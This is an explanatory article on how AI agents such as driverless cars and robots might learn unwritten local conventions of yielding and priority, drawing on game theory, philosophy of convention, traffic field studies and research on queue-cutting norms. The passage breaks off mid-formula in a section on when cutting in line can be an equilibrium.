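# How AI agents can learn to yield and negotiate priority with people under unwritten local conventions

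## What are unwritten conventions of priority?

Unwritten conventions of priority are the shared habits people use to decide who goes first when two people cannot both go at once. People rely on them on the road, in queues and in conversation, mostly without noticing, and they differ between countries, cities and even streets. Priority is the accepted claim to go first. Yielding means giving up or delaying one's own passage or turn so that someone else can go first. An AI agent that acts among people, such as a driverless car, delivery robot or voice assistant, faces the same situations and has to behave in ways the people around it can anticipate.

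A typical case is two cars meeting on a street where parked vehicles leave room for only one. If both drive on, they crash, and if both pull in, each waits for the other. Usually one goes and the other waits a few seconds, without either driver speaking. *Negotiating the traffic* (Chater, Misyak and colleagues, 2019) discusses a similar case, in which a car must move into the oncoming lane to get round an obstruction, and argues that this kind of tacit negotiation is probably a harder problem for driverless cars than perception or control.

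### Law, convention and social norm

Conventions of priority are sometimes partly written down. Under rule 163 of Britain's Highway Code, in the chapter *Using the road*, drivers should give way to oncoming vehicles before passing parked vehicles on their own side. Tennant, Neels and colleagues (2021) explain in *Code, Culture, and Concrete* that "must" marks a legal requirement in the Code and "should" marks advice, although a court can count a breach of the advice against a driver. Where vehicles are parked along both kerbs, under rule 163 both drivers should give way, so the rule doesn't determine who goes first. Driving Test Tips, in *Passing parked cars*, tells learners that nobody has right of way in that case.

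Drivers know that the written rules don't cover everything. In an earlier survey that Tennant and colleagues cite, 88% of 8,971 respondents in 15 countries agreed that "there are unwritten rules" on the road. Some unwritten rules even contradict the written ones. Under the Highway Code, drivers may flash their headlights only to show that they are there, yet British drivers often flash them to invite someone else through. In Italy, drivers flash them as an alternative to the horn.

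Even where law and practice agree, the law may not be the reason for the practice. In *Spontaneous Order*, the economist Robert Sugden (1989) observes that British drivers who break the laws on seat belts, and even on drunken driving, still usually keep left, because everyone else does.

The standard analysis of conventions comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). A convention, in his account, is a regularity in how people behave in a recurring situation, which they follow because they expect others to follow it, and where another regularity would also have worked. His first formulation requires that everyone conforms, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform on condition that the others do. His later versions allow for exceptions and make the possible alternative explicit. Lewis accepts that police and fines add a reason to drive on the right in the United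 States, but he thinks this makes no important difference, because he would drive on the left, "highway patrol or no highway patrol," if he expected the other drivers to.

Bicchieri (2006), in *The Grammar of Society*, counts a rule as a social norm when enough people know of it and prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to. Some people also need to believe that others may punish them for breaking it, with anything from gossip to ostracism. In practice, people are more tempted to break a social norm than a convention. Nobody facing oncoming traffic wants to be in the wrong lane, but a driver who has priority and still lets someone in from a side road loses a few seconds and gets nothing back, so self-interest alone will not sustain that habit. Bicchieri adds that a convention exists only as long as people follow it, while a social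 norm can exist even when people break it or avoid situations where it applies.

Conventions often turn into norms. In traffic, one of her examples, a reckless driver harms other people, so they come to want everyone to conform and blame anyone who doesn't. Some philosophers think Lewis left this out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007), Margaret Gilbert objects that a convention concerns how people should behave as well as how they do, and that Lewis's definition omits the "should". Lewis had already argued that conventions tend to become norms, since a person who breaks one acts against their own preferences and everyone else's. The dispute matters less on a narrow street, because a driver who barges through both takes a risk and offends people.

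### The narrow street as a game

Suppose two drivers, Ann and Ben, choose at the same moment whether to go or yield. The losses in the table below are invented and measured in seconds, with a crash counted as 1,000 seconds for each driver. Each cell lists Ann's loss first, then Ben's.

| | Ben goes | Ben yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes** | 1,000, 1,000 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann yields** | 5, 0 | 15, 15 |

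An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no party would gain by changing only its own choice. It is an equilibrium for Ann to go and Ben to yield, because yielding would raise Ann's loss from 0 to 15 and going would raise Ben's from 5 to 1,000. It is also an equilibrium for Ben to go and Ann to yield, for the same reason. It is not an equilibrium for both to yield, since either driver could save 15 seconds by going.

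So there are two stable outcomes, and nothing in the table favours one over the other. Bicchieri notes that, as is well known in game theory, players usually can't work out which equilibrium to play just from knowing the structure of the game and that the other players are rational.

If the drivers have nothing else to go on, one equilibrium remains that treats them alike. It is a mixed equilibrium, meaning that each driver leaves the choice to chance. Let p be the probability that the other driver goes. Going then costs 1,000p on average. Yielding costs 5 seconds if the other goes and 15 if the other yields, which averages 5p + 15(1 − p). A driver is willing to randomise only when the two are equal:

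1,000p = 5p + 15(1 − p)

This gives 1,010p = 15, so p = 15/1,010, or about 1.5%. Each driver expects to lose 1,000p, which is about 14.9 seconds.

That is barely better than a guaranteed standoff. Both drivers yield in about 97% of meetings, one passes while the other waits in about 3%, and they crash in roughly one meeting in 4,500. Increasing the crash penalty does not help, because p shrinks and the expected loss rises towards 15 seconds. Under any shared rule that favours each driver equally often, each loses 0 seconds half the time and 5 seconds half the time, an average of 2.5 seconds.

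The 1.5% figure also means that a driver in this game should go only when at least 98.5% sure that the other will yield. More generally, Lewis says that the confidence a person needs before doing their part depends on what they stand to lose if the others don't do theirs. Here the loss is large, so a vague impression of how people drive locally isn't enough.

The narrow street differs slightly from a game of "chicken", a common label that Chater and colleagues use for their version of the scene. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other to test their nerve, and each would rather that both swerved than swerve alone. On the narrow street, yielding together (15 seconds) is worse than yielding alone (5 seconds), because the drivers still have to sort out who goes. Chater and colleagues also say that if both give way, the result is deadlock. Sugden (2005), in *Coordination*, ranks the outcomes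 for two cars approaching a crossroads in the same order as the table above.

This difference determines whether the situation meets Lewis's definition. He requires a coordination equilibrium, in which nobody would have been better off if any one person, themselves included, had acted differently. When Ann goes and Ben yields, Ben is glad that Ann goes, because he would wait longer if she stopped too. In chicken, the driver who swerves wishes the other had swerved as well, so there is no coordination equilibrium. On a narrow street, then, yielding to a driver who is already yielding does not help that driver.

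### How a visible difference selects the outcome

Drivers escape the mixed equilibrium when both can see something that distinguishes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which two friends want to eat together but prefer different restaurants. Each can expect a payoff of 2/3 if they randomise separately, because they often end up apart, and 3/2 if both follow a single coin toss, because they always meet. Game theorists call the second arrangement a correlated equilibrium, in which the players tie their choices to a common signal and neither gains by ignoring it. A traffic light is such a signal. Where there is no light, the slope of the street or the order of arrival can serve as the signal. Under the rule "the car going uphill goes first", the downhill driver waits 5 seconds while the uphill driver goes, and neither has to guess what the other will do.

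Lewis describes a rule of this kind from his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both parties rang back, or both waited, they would not be reconnected. Residents settled on having the original caller ring back. Newcomers learned the rule from others or from experience, and it lasted about a decade, until the cut-offs ended. In Lewis's view, it would have worked almost as well for the person called, the older person, or the person whose name came first alphabetically to ring back.

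Biologists have found the same logic in contests between animals. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) studied differences between contestants that have little effect on what each stands to gain or on who would win a fight, such as which animal discovered a resource first. They showed that the stable strategy will usually be to let the difference decide the contest without a fight. As *Zebra Spiders May Use Uncorrelated Asymmetries to Settle Contests* restates their argument, "discoverer wins" and "latecomer wins" would each be stable.

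Some differences do affect the losses a little. *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, part of the Highway Code, advises drivers on single-track roads to give way to road users coming uphill whenever possible, and stopping on a climb may well be more trouble than stopping on a descent. Suppose yielding delays the uphill driver by 8 seconds instead of 5. The rule "downhill goes first" is then slightly wasteful but still stable, because an uphill driver who defies it loses 1,000 instead of 8. Lewis says much the same about driving on the right, which suits a mostly right-handed population in left-hand-drive cars but is still a convention.

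Both drivers also have to read a signal the same way. Maynard Smith and Parker found that fights break out when the contestants have imperfect information about the difference between them. On the narrow street, even a small error rate matters. Suppose the rule is "first to arrive goes", and each driver independently misjudges who was first in one meeting out of a hundred. A driver who believes they were first then faces about a 2% chance that the other driver will go too. That is above the 1.5% threshold, so the rule is no longer worth following. This simple model leaves out that real drivers slow down, look again and correct themselves. Still, it suggests why a slope, which both drivers can see, may work better than arrival order when they arrive at nearly the same time.

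### Opposite rules in neighbouring towns

Suppose two towns have identical streets, but the uphill car goes first in one and the downhill car goes first in the other. Drivers in both towns lose an average of 2.5 seconds per meeting, and no driver gains by breaking the local rule. An observer who knew everything about the streets, the cars and the drivers' wish to get home could not work out which town had which rule.

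A driver who carries the first town's rule into the second gets every meeting wrong. Half the time both cars go, which counts as a loss of 1,000 seconds, and half the time both yield and lose 15 seconds, for an average loss of 507.5 seconds. Always yielding is far safer, but the visitor then loses 10 seconds per meeting, four times what a local loses, and the local drivers who meet the visitor lose 7.5 seconds instead of 2.5.

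General skill is not enough for an agent to work out which rule the town follows. Quick reactions might prevent a crash, but the two cars would still be stopped in the road without having settled who goes first. Better reasoning does not identify the town's rule, because both rules are equilibria. An agent trained by self-play, meaning practice against copies of itself, would learn some rule, but not necessarily the town's. In virtual bargaining, each driver acts on the agreement the two would reach if they could talk, but that agreement depends on what both already take for granted, which can include local custom.

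The agent therefore needs evidence about the place, and one observation is rarely enough. The car that went first may have been going uphill, but it may also have arrived first, or been a bus. Lewis notices the same ambiguity when a phone call is cut off. If I rang you yesterday and rang back when the line dropped, and today you rang me, the precedent supports either my ringing back again or your ringing back as the original caller. The agent can tell the candidate rules apart only from cases in which they would lead to different outcomes. In *Spontaneous order*, Collins quotes Sugden's suggestion that conventions spread by analogy from one setting to another, with a bridge too narrow for two vehicles as the example. Analogy gives a newcomer a reasonable first guess, but the guess may be wrong because a street can resemble several others that have different rules.

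Asking the residents may not settle it either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tyler Burge argued against Lewis that people can follow a convention while believing that no alternative exists, so residents might describe their own rule as simply how one drives. Recordings of who passed first can reveal the regularity, but Bicchieri warns that behaviour alone does not show whether a norm lies behind it. An agent also needs evidence of what local drivers expect of one another to find out whether they would resent a breach or merely be surprised.

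## How do road users settle who goes first?

In the narrow-street game, Ann and Ben each chose once, at the same moment. Real drivers usually see each other several seconds before they meet, so each can watch the other and adjust. They mostly use those seconds to change speed or position, and much less often to wave, flash their lights or try to catch the other person's eye.

*Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) calls the underlying problem a space-sharing conflict. This exists when an observer can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to be in the same place at the same time in the near future. An interaction requires at least two of them to behave in a way that looks like a response to the conflict. If a pedestrian waits for a car and the driver passes without noticing, there is no interaction, because only the pedestrian has adapted. It might be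 an interaction if the driver had seen the pedestrian and deliberately looked away to show that the car wasn't going to stop.

The definition refers to an observer because nobody on the road has full information. A driver may see an obvious conflict with a pedestrian who has not noticed it because they are looking at a phone. Researchers who watch from the pavement or work from recordings have the same difficulty, since they can see movements but have to guess at intentions.

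### From approach to passage

Suppose a driver is doing 50 km/h towards a pedestrian who wants to cross at a spot with no traffic lights or zebra crossing. Both gather information as the car approaches. Lee and Domeyer's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions* summarises a virtual-reality experiment in which Theisen and colleagues found that head movements were the main early sign that a pedestrian intended to cross, while walking speed became the better sign later.

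The driver then slows a little or keeps going at the same speed. Markkula and colleagues list slowing down among the ways people yield, and holding speed or speeding up among the ways they claim priority. A change of speed also changes how much time the pedestrian has to cross, which a wave of the hand does not. A car 60 metres away reaches the pedestrian in 4.3 seconds at 50 km/h and in 7.2 seconds at 30 km/h. If the driver has already dropped to 30, the pedestrian has almost three extra seconds, about enough to cross one lane, even if they have misread what the driver meant.

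The pedestrian then responds by stepping forward, hurrying or stopping, and the driver reacts. Lee and Domeyer report that Pipkorn and colleagues studied American driving recordings and found that driver and pedestrian exchanged cues in both directions in 60% of encounters. The exchange usually came at the beginning, and later only one of the two was still signalling. Lee and Domeyer also describe a British experiment that linked a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator. Drivers tended to decide either early or late, rarely in between. They steered slightly towards the pedestrian when yielding and away when not.

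A road user is committed once they can no longer back out. A driver travelling at 50 km/h with a one-second reaction time needs about 46 metres to stop with gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared, and about 28 metres with hard braking at 7 metres per second squared. The car takes 1.3 seconds to go from the last point where the driver can yield comfortably to the last point where they can stop in time. These braking rates are only illustrative, but a driver who decides late to yield has to brake hard, which is unpleasant for everyone, and a pedestrian may not trust the car to stop. The pedestrian commits later than the driver, since someone on foot can stop or step back within a pace or two.

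Finally, one of them passes and the other follows. People sometimes respond by raising a hand in thanks or sounding the horn. Markkula and colleagues put these signals in a separate category because they express a view of what the other person did and don't affect who goes first. They may still affect the next encounter, if disapproval helps sustain a social norm.

### Speed and position against eye contact and gesture

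The most detailed European evidence comes from *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2020). In late 2017, observers recorded 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich, all on roads with a 50 km/h limit. Nobody honked, and two drivers flashed their lights. The observers recorded what the driver's hands did in 475 encounters and saw a gesture in 19 (4%). About 6% of pedestrians gestured.

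These counts are good evidence about gestures but provide little evidence about eye contact. Most pedestrians (89%) looked towards the approaching vehicle, but the study didn't record whether they met the driver's eye. The team had planned to record this but dropped the category after a pilot because observers on the street couldn't reliably tell when it happened.

Lee and colleagues also questioned 144 pedestrians who had just crossed. Only 27% said they had used eye contact to show that they meant to cross. About half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver, and they relied more on cues such as the vehicle's speed and distance. The Munich answers looked different, but they came from only 14 people. The researchers acknowledge that people may also use cues without being aware of it.

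Studies using other methods also found little explicit communication. Dey and Terken (2017), in *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, coded video of busy traffic and concluded that eye contact played no major role and that explicit communication was "rare to non-existent". Felbel and colleagues asked drivers on German motorways to describe lane changes aloud. Lee and Domeyer report that 42% of the cues in that study were movements, 45% concerned the context, such as the spacing between vehicles, and 13% were explicit signals, including indicators.

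Gestures may still matter even if people use them in only 4% of encounters, because those could be the few that movement has failed to settle. Lee and colleagues made their observations outside the rush hour, and they expect more explicit communication on slower roads, at close range and when both parties have stopped. Lee and Domeyer also note that explicit cues become more frequent as road users get closer to each other. In *Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area*, Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues looked at cases where drivers yielded to pedestrians, and argue that movement alone may not be enough when the situation is ambiguous.

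A car's movement can be ambiguous. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, had 50 New York drivers meet computer-controlled cars at junctions in a virtual-reality simulator. One version of the car slowed down and then rolled towards the junction at a low, steady speed. The researchers intended this as yielding, but participants couldn't tell whether the car was waiting for them or about to go. One called it "pushy aggressive", because some drivers inch forward like that to hurry others along. Participants reported more hesitation with this car than with one that drove through without yielding. A car may therefore show that it is yielding more clearly by noticeably slowing down or stopping than by moving at a low speed.

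### Order of arrival, left turns and flashing lights

Yang and colleagues also asked their participants how they decide whether to yield. Participants mentioned arrival order in 46 of the 50 interviews and the other driver's turning intention in 36. Only four people mentioned the rule in New York's driver's manual that the driver on the left yields to the driver on the right when both stop at the same time.

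The manual's rule only covers ties, so a driver can rely on arrival order almost all the time and still obey it. The contrast between 92% and 8% therefore doesn't amount to a rejection of the law. Participants mainly differed from the manual on how to break a tie. Most believed that a car turning left must yield to a car going straight, whichever side that car comes from. New York requires a left-turning driver to yield to oncoming traffic, and the participants may have extended that rule to cars arriving from the side.

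In Pittsburgh, the first driver waiting to turn left often goes ahead of the oncoming traffic when the light turns green, and the oncoming drivers briefly hold back to allow it. Locals call this the Pittsburgh left. The law gives priority to the oncoming drivers, so the custom depends on them knowing about it. A newcomer who sets off on green may find a car turning across their path.

In Germany, the vehicle from the right has priority at junctions without signs or signals. Zhang and Theisen (2024) filmed one such T-junction for 12 days for *Do cyclists disregard 'priority-to-the-right' more often than motorists?*. As Lee and Domeyer summarise the findings, cyclists were more likely than motorists to disregard the rule, but both groups were more likely to give up their priority if they arrived later, if they were turning right, or if the other person was already near the middle of the road.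 Order of arrival therefore influences behaviour even though the rule ignores it. An agent that knew only the German rule would often wait for the wrong person, or go when others expected it to wait.

Signals such as the headlight flash are harder to interpret. Markkula and colleagues cite field observations by Portouli, Nathanael and Marmaras in which drivers flashed to yield, to announce that they were going first, and to tell a slower driver ahead to speed up or move over. The meaning of a flash can therefore vary within one set of observations as well as between countries, so an agent would need to consider what the car is doing too. A flash probably means "go ahead" if the car is braking, but probably not if it is holding its speed. The observations in Leeds, Athens and Munich included only two flashes in 701 encounters, too few to show whether local meanings differ.

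Drivers' reasons for honking vary within countries too. In the United States and Canada, drivers mainly honk to warn of danger, but New Yorkers also honk out of impatience, according to *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

The designer Don Norman wrote in 1992 that drivers entering Mexico City's roundabouts avoided eye contact, because drivers who showed they had noticed the others would have to give way, while those who seemed oblivious could press on. He thought that this wouldn't work in most of the United States. *Cross-national differences in drivers' eye contact and traffic violations* (De Winter, Onkhar and Dodou, 2025) tested this well-known story by showing 3,857 drivers in 20 countries a picture of a chaotic roundabout and asking what they would do.

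Mexicans and Americans scored almost the same on avoiding eye contact to get in, at 2.73 and 2.64 on a five-point scale. When respondents explained their answers, 6% of Mexicans, 3% of Americans and 1% of Dutch drivers gave Norman's reason, and the difference between Mexico and the United States was not statistically significant. Mexicans were significantly more likely than Americans to say that they *made* eye contact to ask to be let in or to insist on it. The survey therefore gives Norman's trick little support, but it suggests that drivers in Mexico use eye contact more to negotiate. Respondents were describing what they would do in an imagined situation, and drivers may not know where they look.

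### How much of the difference is local culture?

A difference between two cities may come from the people, or from the road, the traffic, the law or the police. Four of the six observations by Lee and colleagues were in Munich, so they show how much the site matters even within one city.

| Site | Encounters | Who has priority | Drivers who slowed for the pedestrian | Drivers who stopped for the pedestrian |
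|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, intersection | 200 | Driver | 30% | 7% |
| Athens, intersection | 211 | Driver | 17% | 9% |
| Munich, intersection | 107 | Driver | 21% | 21% |
| Munich, traffic island | 87 | Driver | 11% | 10% |
| Munich, jaywalking spot | 25 | Driver | 0% | 0% |
| Munich, zebra crossing | 71 | Pedestrian | 73% | 55% |

The same encounter can count in both of the last two columns. The share of drivers who slowed varies by 13 percentage points across the three intersections, but by 73 points within Munich. Someone who compared a zebra crossing in one country with a jaywalking spot in another would find a large difference caused by the type of site, and could mistake it for a cultural one.

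Even the three intersections don't give a clear ranking, because Leeds drivers were the most likely to slow but Munich drivers were the most likely to stop. The gap in slowing between Leeds and Athens is too large to attribute to chance, but the percentages aren't adjusted for other differences between the streets. In Leeds, 58% of drivers slowed because of other vehicles, against 18% in Athens, which suggests that Leeds had heavier traffic. Young adults also made up 83% of the pedestrians in Leeds, against 24% in Athens.

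Drivers don't always yield at zebra crossings. Lee and colleagues cite observations by Sucha and colleagues in the Czech city of Olomouc, where 36% of drivers failed to yield.

Layout also complicates the comparison of American and German roundabouts in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020), which used recorded driving to infer whether each driver was acting egoistically, courteously or confidently. Among drivers entering past a yield sign, the paper classed 31.0% of the driving as courteous in the United States and 14.4% in Germany. But these were different roundabouts, and the two countries looked similar once drivers were inside. Formal priority had an effect about as large as the national gap. In one comparison, 27% of the driving was egoistic among cars trying to merge, compared with 46% among cars already in the roundabout,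 which had the right of way.

A simulator can remove differences in road layout. DiPirro, Sandhaus and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Cultural Differences in Naturalistic Driving Interactions*, put 85 pairs of people, 43 in New York and 42 in Haifa, through the same virtual junctions. The two drivers in each pair had paths that met, and they had to work out who would go first. After excluding pairs who felt motion sick and encounters without a real interaction, the team compared 380 recordings. Israeli drivers took sharper left turns than New Yorkers and accelerated more slowly in a merging scenario.

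DiPirro and colleagues conclude that driving differs clearly between the two places, but their statistical tests give this only limited support. Only one of the 20 results in their main table falls below the usual 5% threshold, which is what chance alone would produce. They note that each group contained only 8 to 25 recordings, and that their measure captures how far driving departs from a baseline but not in which direction. *Characterizing Human Feedback-Based Control in Naturalistic Driving Interactions* (2025) provides firmer evidence by modelling how drivers in the two places respond to the distance between the cars. As they approached the junction, New Yorkers tended to speed up where Israelis slowed down, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. An agent that accelerated towards a junction as New Yorkers tend to might therefore surprise drivers in Haifa.

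Drivers tested on the same virtual road may still differ because of the traffic laws they are used to. DiPirro and colleagues suspect that the left turns differ because Israeli drivers turn left only when oncoming traffic has stopped, while New Yorkers often turn through gaps in it. People bring those habits into the simulator, so it is hard to say whether the difference is cultural. The cause may not matter much for an agent that only needs to predict the next driver. It matters more when a city changes a law or a type of junction, because habits that depend on it may disappear.

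Wealth and enforcement are harder to separate from culture, because they vary across whole countries. In the survey by de Winter and colleagues, drivers in richer countries more often said that eye contact was unnecessary (the correlation with national income was 0.61 across the 20 countries). The researchers suggest that better roads, signals and markings may leave less to negotiate, and that weaker enforcement may encourage rule-breaking in poorer countries, but a survey can't test either idea. The national samples also differed, with men making up 58% of respondents in Mexico and 35% in the United States. *Role of Culture, Income Level and Governance Quality on Driver Behaviours* (Arslan and Özkan, 2024) addresses the problem more directly by examining whether the quality of government helps explain why road safety varies even between countries with similar cultures and incomes.

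National averages also hide a lot of overlap. *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, reports differences in highway driving between Germany, China and the United States. But *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Car-Following Dynamics* (2025) compared ten datasets from several countries and found substantial overlap in how people follow and brake, along with significant differences in the time gap they leave. If yielding varies in the same way, knowing the country would improve an agent's first guess about a driver, but the agent would soon learn more from the driver's own movements.

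### Turning observed practice into rules

Numbers like these leave out much of what people notice on a street. In *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles*, the social scientists Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin (2016) describe working with engineers who were building a driverless car. The engineers asked for state transition diagrams, which would list the states a road user can be in, such as "waiting" or "crossing", and what causes each change of state. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin understood why the engineers needed the diagrams, but found them extremely difficult to produce and felt that they left out something essential.

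In one of their examples, two women step into the road at a junction, then stop, look around and point. Their position and movement suggest that they are crossing, but a waiting driver realises that they are together and working out where to go, and drives on. In another example, a woman takes a large step into the road from behind a parked car. An algorithm that treats her as a moving object might predict a collision, but a person sees a driver walking round to her own door. In both cases, the correct prediction depends on knowing what people are doing together or are about to do. A longer list of postures and gaze directions might not help with the next case, which will look a little different.

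The engineers had more success with a practice they named piggybacking. At an American four-way stop, cars go in order of arrival, and the car on the right goes first when there is a conflict. Suppose a blue car arrived before a yellow one, but a red car crossing the junction is blocking the blue car's path. The yellow car may then go out of turn, at the same time as the red one. This breaks the rule, but other drivers accept it, perhaps because the blue car couldn't have moved anyway and so loses little or nothing. The engineers were eager to program piggybacking because their system could already perceive everything it required, namely the order of arrival and whether a path was clear.

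Negotiation by gesture was much harder to program. At one four-way stop, a woman held her partner back and waved a driver on, the driver waved the couple on in return, and they crossed. To take part, a car would have to follow the pedestrians' behaviour continuously and revise its plan as they responded, which was far beyond the system's abilities at the time. The team had hoped to build a light strip that could negotiate this way, but settled for one that displayed what the car intended to do.

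## What rules do queues follow?

The basic rule of a queue is first come, first served. People stand in order of arrival, so anyone can see who is next, whereas drivers at a four-way stop have to remember who arrived first. White, Bhui and colleagues (2024) note in *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles* that Americans see the rule as fair because it favours whoever has waited longest. In *Queue Culture* (1969), the psychologist Leon Mann described the long overnight queue as a small social system with informal rules about pushing in, keeping places and taking breaks.

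### Holding a place and objecting to intruders

Few people can stand in line all night, so long queues need rules for leaving and coming back. A football supporter writing in The Roar (2023), an Australian sports site, remembers a brother drawing up a roster for minding the family's place in a ticket queue. By the grand final, they were slipping away to the cinema at night to escape the cold. A contributor to the magazine Open describes waiting in a café for a text message after paying someone further ahead $2–3 to hold a place, a practice dating from the Soviet era. In both cases, people kept their places while they were away, so an agent would be wrong to treat every returning customer as a queue-jumper.

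Stanley Milgram and colleagues (1986) tested what happens when someone cuts in line. They sent confederates, assistants posing as ordinary customers, to 129 queues in New York, at betting shops, railway stations and elsewhere. According to PsyBlog's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?*, the confederate stepped in between the third and fourth person, said "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here," and faced forward, then left after a minute, or earlier if someone told them off.

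People physically removed the intruder about 10% of the time. In about half the queues, nobody reacted, even with a dirty look. White and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people rebuff most unjustified attempts to cut in, but these figures support a weaker claim. An agent that learned only from recordings of such queues might wrongly conclude from people's silence that cutting in is acceptable.

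Objections became more common when two confederates cut in together. People behind the intruder were also more likely to protest than people in front, according to Psychology in Action's *Milgram's Other Work*. Both results fit self-interest, since only the people behind lose a place, and they lose two when two people cut in. But people were less likely to object when the experimenters had also placed confederates in the queue who let the intruder in without protest.

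Psychology in Action takes this to mean that people look to others for how to behave. The people in line may instead have thought that objecting was someone else's job. France Leclerc, who ran four studies of queues with colleagues, told the Los Angeles Times (*Reading Between the (Long) Lines*, 1992) that the person right behind the intruder is under "a lot of pressure" because others expect them to speak up. If that person says nothing, people further back may assume that the intruder has permission.

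Self-interest doesn't fully explain why people object to queue-jumping. The British Psychological Society reports surveys in which U2 fans said they would be equally upset whether someone pushed in ahead of them or behind them. An intruder behind them wouldn't directly delay them, so their answers seem more like support for a social norm, although the researchers suggest that fans may also fear the queue breaking down. The fans were predicting their own reactions, whereas Milgram's team observed what people did.

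### Queues without a line

People can keep to the order of arrival without standing in line. In Spain and Cuba, someone arriving at a shop or bus stop often asks who is last, then waits wherever they like. They only need to remember the person ahead of them. Fans who camp outside Australian concerts often write a number on each new arrival with a marker pen. Wexler (2015), in *Re-thinking queue culture*, contrasts the classic waiting line with waiting rooms and number systems, where a customer's position in the room doesn't show when their turn will come.

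Elsewhere, order of arrival may not count. In *The Rules We Live By*, a Canadian living in Germany recalls gasping when passengers there all rushed the train at once instead of boarding in the order they had arrived. This is one newcomer's impression, but an agent could easily make the same mistake of expecting people to board in order. A robot that waited at the back might never board, while one that pushed forward in a Canadian station would offend people. The Darden School of Business' *A Quick Queue … or a Long One* summarises observations by Elliott Weiss and colleagues that the rules of waiting, and how people feel about it, vary around the world.

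### When do people accept cutting in?

Even where people queue strictly, they allow exceptions. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, gave 407 people short stories about someone who wanted to skip a line, and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each respondent read about a deli (12 stories), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). In one deli story, a customer wanted to replace a dropped spoon, and in another, a diabetic customer urgently needed sugar. At the airport, one passenger's flight left in 20 minutes and another's in three hours.

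Respondents said whether cutting in was acceptable. They also used a scale from −50 (a lot worse off) to +50 (a lot better off) to rate how it would affect the cutter, the people in line, and everyone else if all people in that situation did the same.

Approval of cutting in varied by degrees across the stories, whereas a rule of "never cut in" would have kept it close to zero in all of them. Respondents also didn't simply approve whenever someone wanted something other than what the queue was for, such as a spoon rather than a sandwich. They were less likely to approve when they thought other people would be worse off, and their answers to the question about everyone doing the same had the strongest link to their verdicts. The benefit to the cutter had no clear effect. Answers about the airport differed from those about the deli and bathroom, but the reasons for cutting in also differed,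 so the setting may not be the cause.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025), in a short paper with the same title, tested how well a model could predict each yes-or-no verdict. Their model starts with the location and the reason for cutting in, estimates how a respondent would rate the consequences, and then picks the most common verdict for those ratings. The best version was right 78.7% of the time, which was better than two common machine learning methods, a random forest (76.5%) and a support vector machine (71.2%), but only equal to XGBoost. The abstract's claim that the model outperforms standard methods is therefore too strong. The model's errors may be partly due to people disagreeing about these cases.

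Respondents may also have remembered similar situations from their own lives. To avoid this, Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2022), in *Flexibility in Moral Cognition*, showed 58 people clips of a video game in which eight characters line up to fetch water. Some maps have only one place to draw water, so the characters need a line to share it fairly. On others, they can use several wells or a long stream at once. The table shows how often participants found it acceptable for a character to leave the line and go straight to the water.

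| Characters leaving the line | Line needed | No line needed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28% | 89.1% |
| Three or four | 57.3% | 96.6% |
| All eight | 72% | 95.4% |

The purpose of the line clearly mattered, and the total delay did not explain the difference. When a line was needed, participants also became more tolerant as more characters abandoned it. But 28% of judgements were still negative when all eight had left and no line remained.

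### What if everyone did it?

Universalization means asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. Participants in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) were told the consequences, for example that a village's fish would run out once seven people used a new kind of hook. *When it is not out of line to get out of line* (Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people work out the consequences for themselves.

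They used 39 maps of the water game and simulated what would happen on each if every character headed straight for the water. The characters took the shortest path, treated one another as obstacles and planned again at every step. The researchers then scored each map:

universalizability = (total time if all queue − total time if all go straight to the water) / (last character's time if all queue)

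Suppose eight characters queue at a single well and finish after 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80 steps, for a total of 360. If they all rush the well and get in each other's way, the total might rise to 520, giving a score of (360 − 520)/80 = −2. Now suppose one character cuts in through a gap while the others keep queuing, and the total falls to 350. Cutting in saves time here, but it would work badly if everyone did it. In a similar case in the experiment, participants judged that the cutter was wrong even though the total time fell.

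One group of 49 people rated how acceptable it was for a single character to leave the line. Another 50 estimated how well things would go if everyone did it, and their estimates correlated strongly with the simulation's results (0.84). The team then tried to predict the first group's ratings from the universalizability score and four measures of what actually happened: total time, places lost by others, time lost by others, and the gap between the first and last to finish.

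Predictions based on all five measures correlated with average ratings at 0.891. The correlation fell to 0.839 without universalization and to 0.830 without places lost. People therefore seem to imagine everyone cutting in, but they care at least as much about whether anyone loses a place. Universalization helped predict the answers of 64% of participants, so not everybody appears to reason this way. All but one of the people who gave moral ratings grew up in the United States, so it's unclear whether the pattern holds elsewhere.

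There is also a self-interested reason to let an urgent person in, because you may be the urgent one next time. Allon and Hanany (2012), in *Cutting in Line*, worked out when customers would accept this without a manager telling them to. As White and colleagues present the result, the practice can be an equilibrium when

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ [cL/(cH − cL)] × [1/(α(1 − α))]

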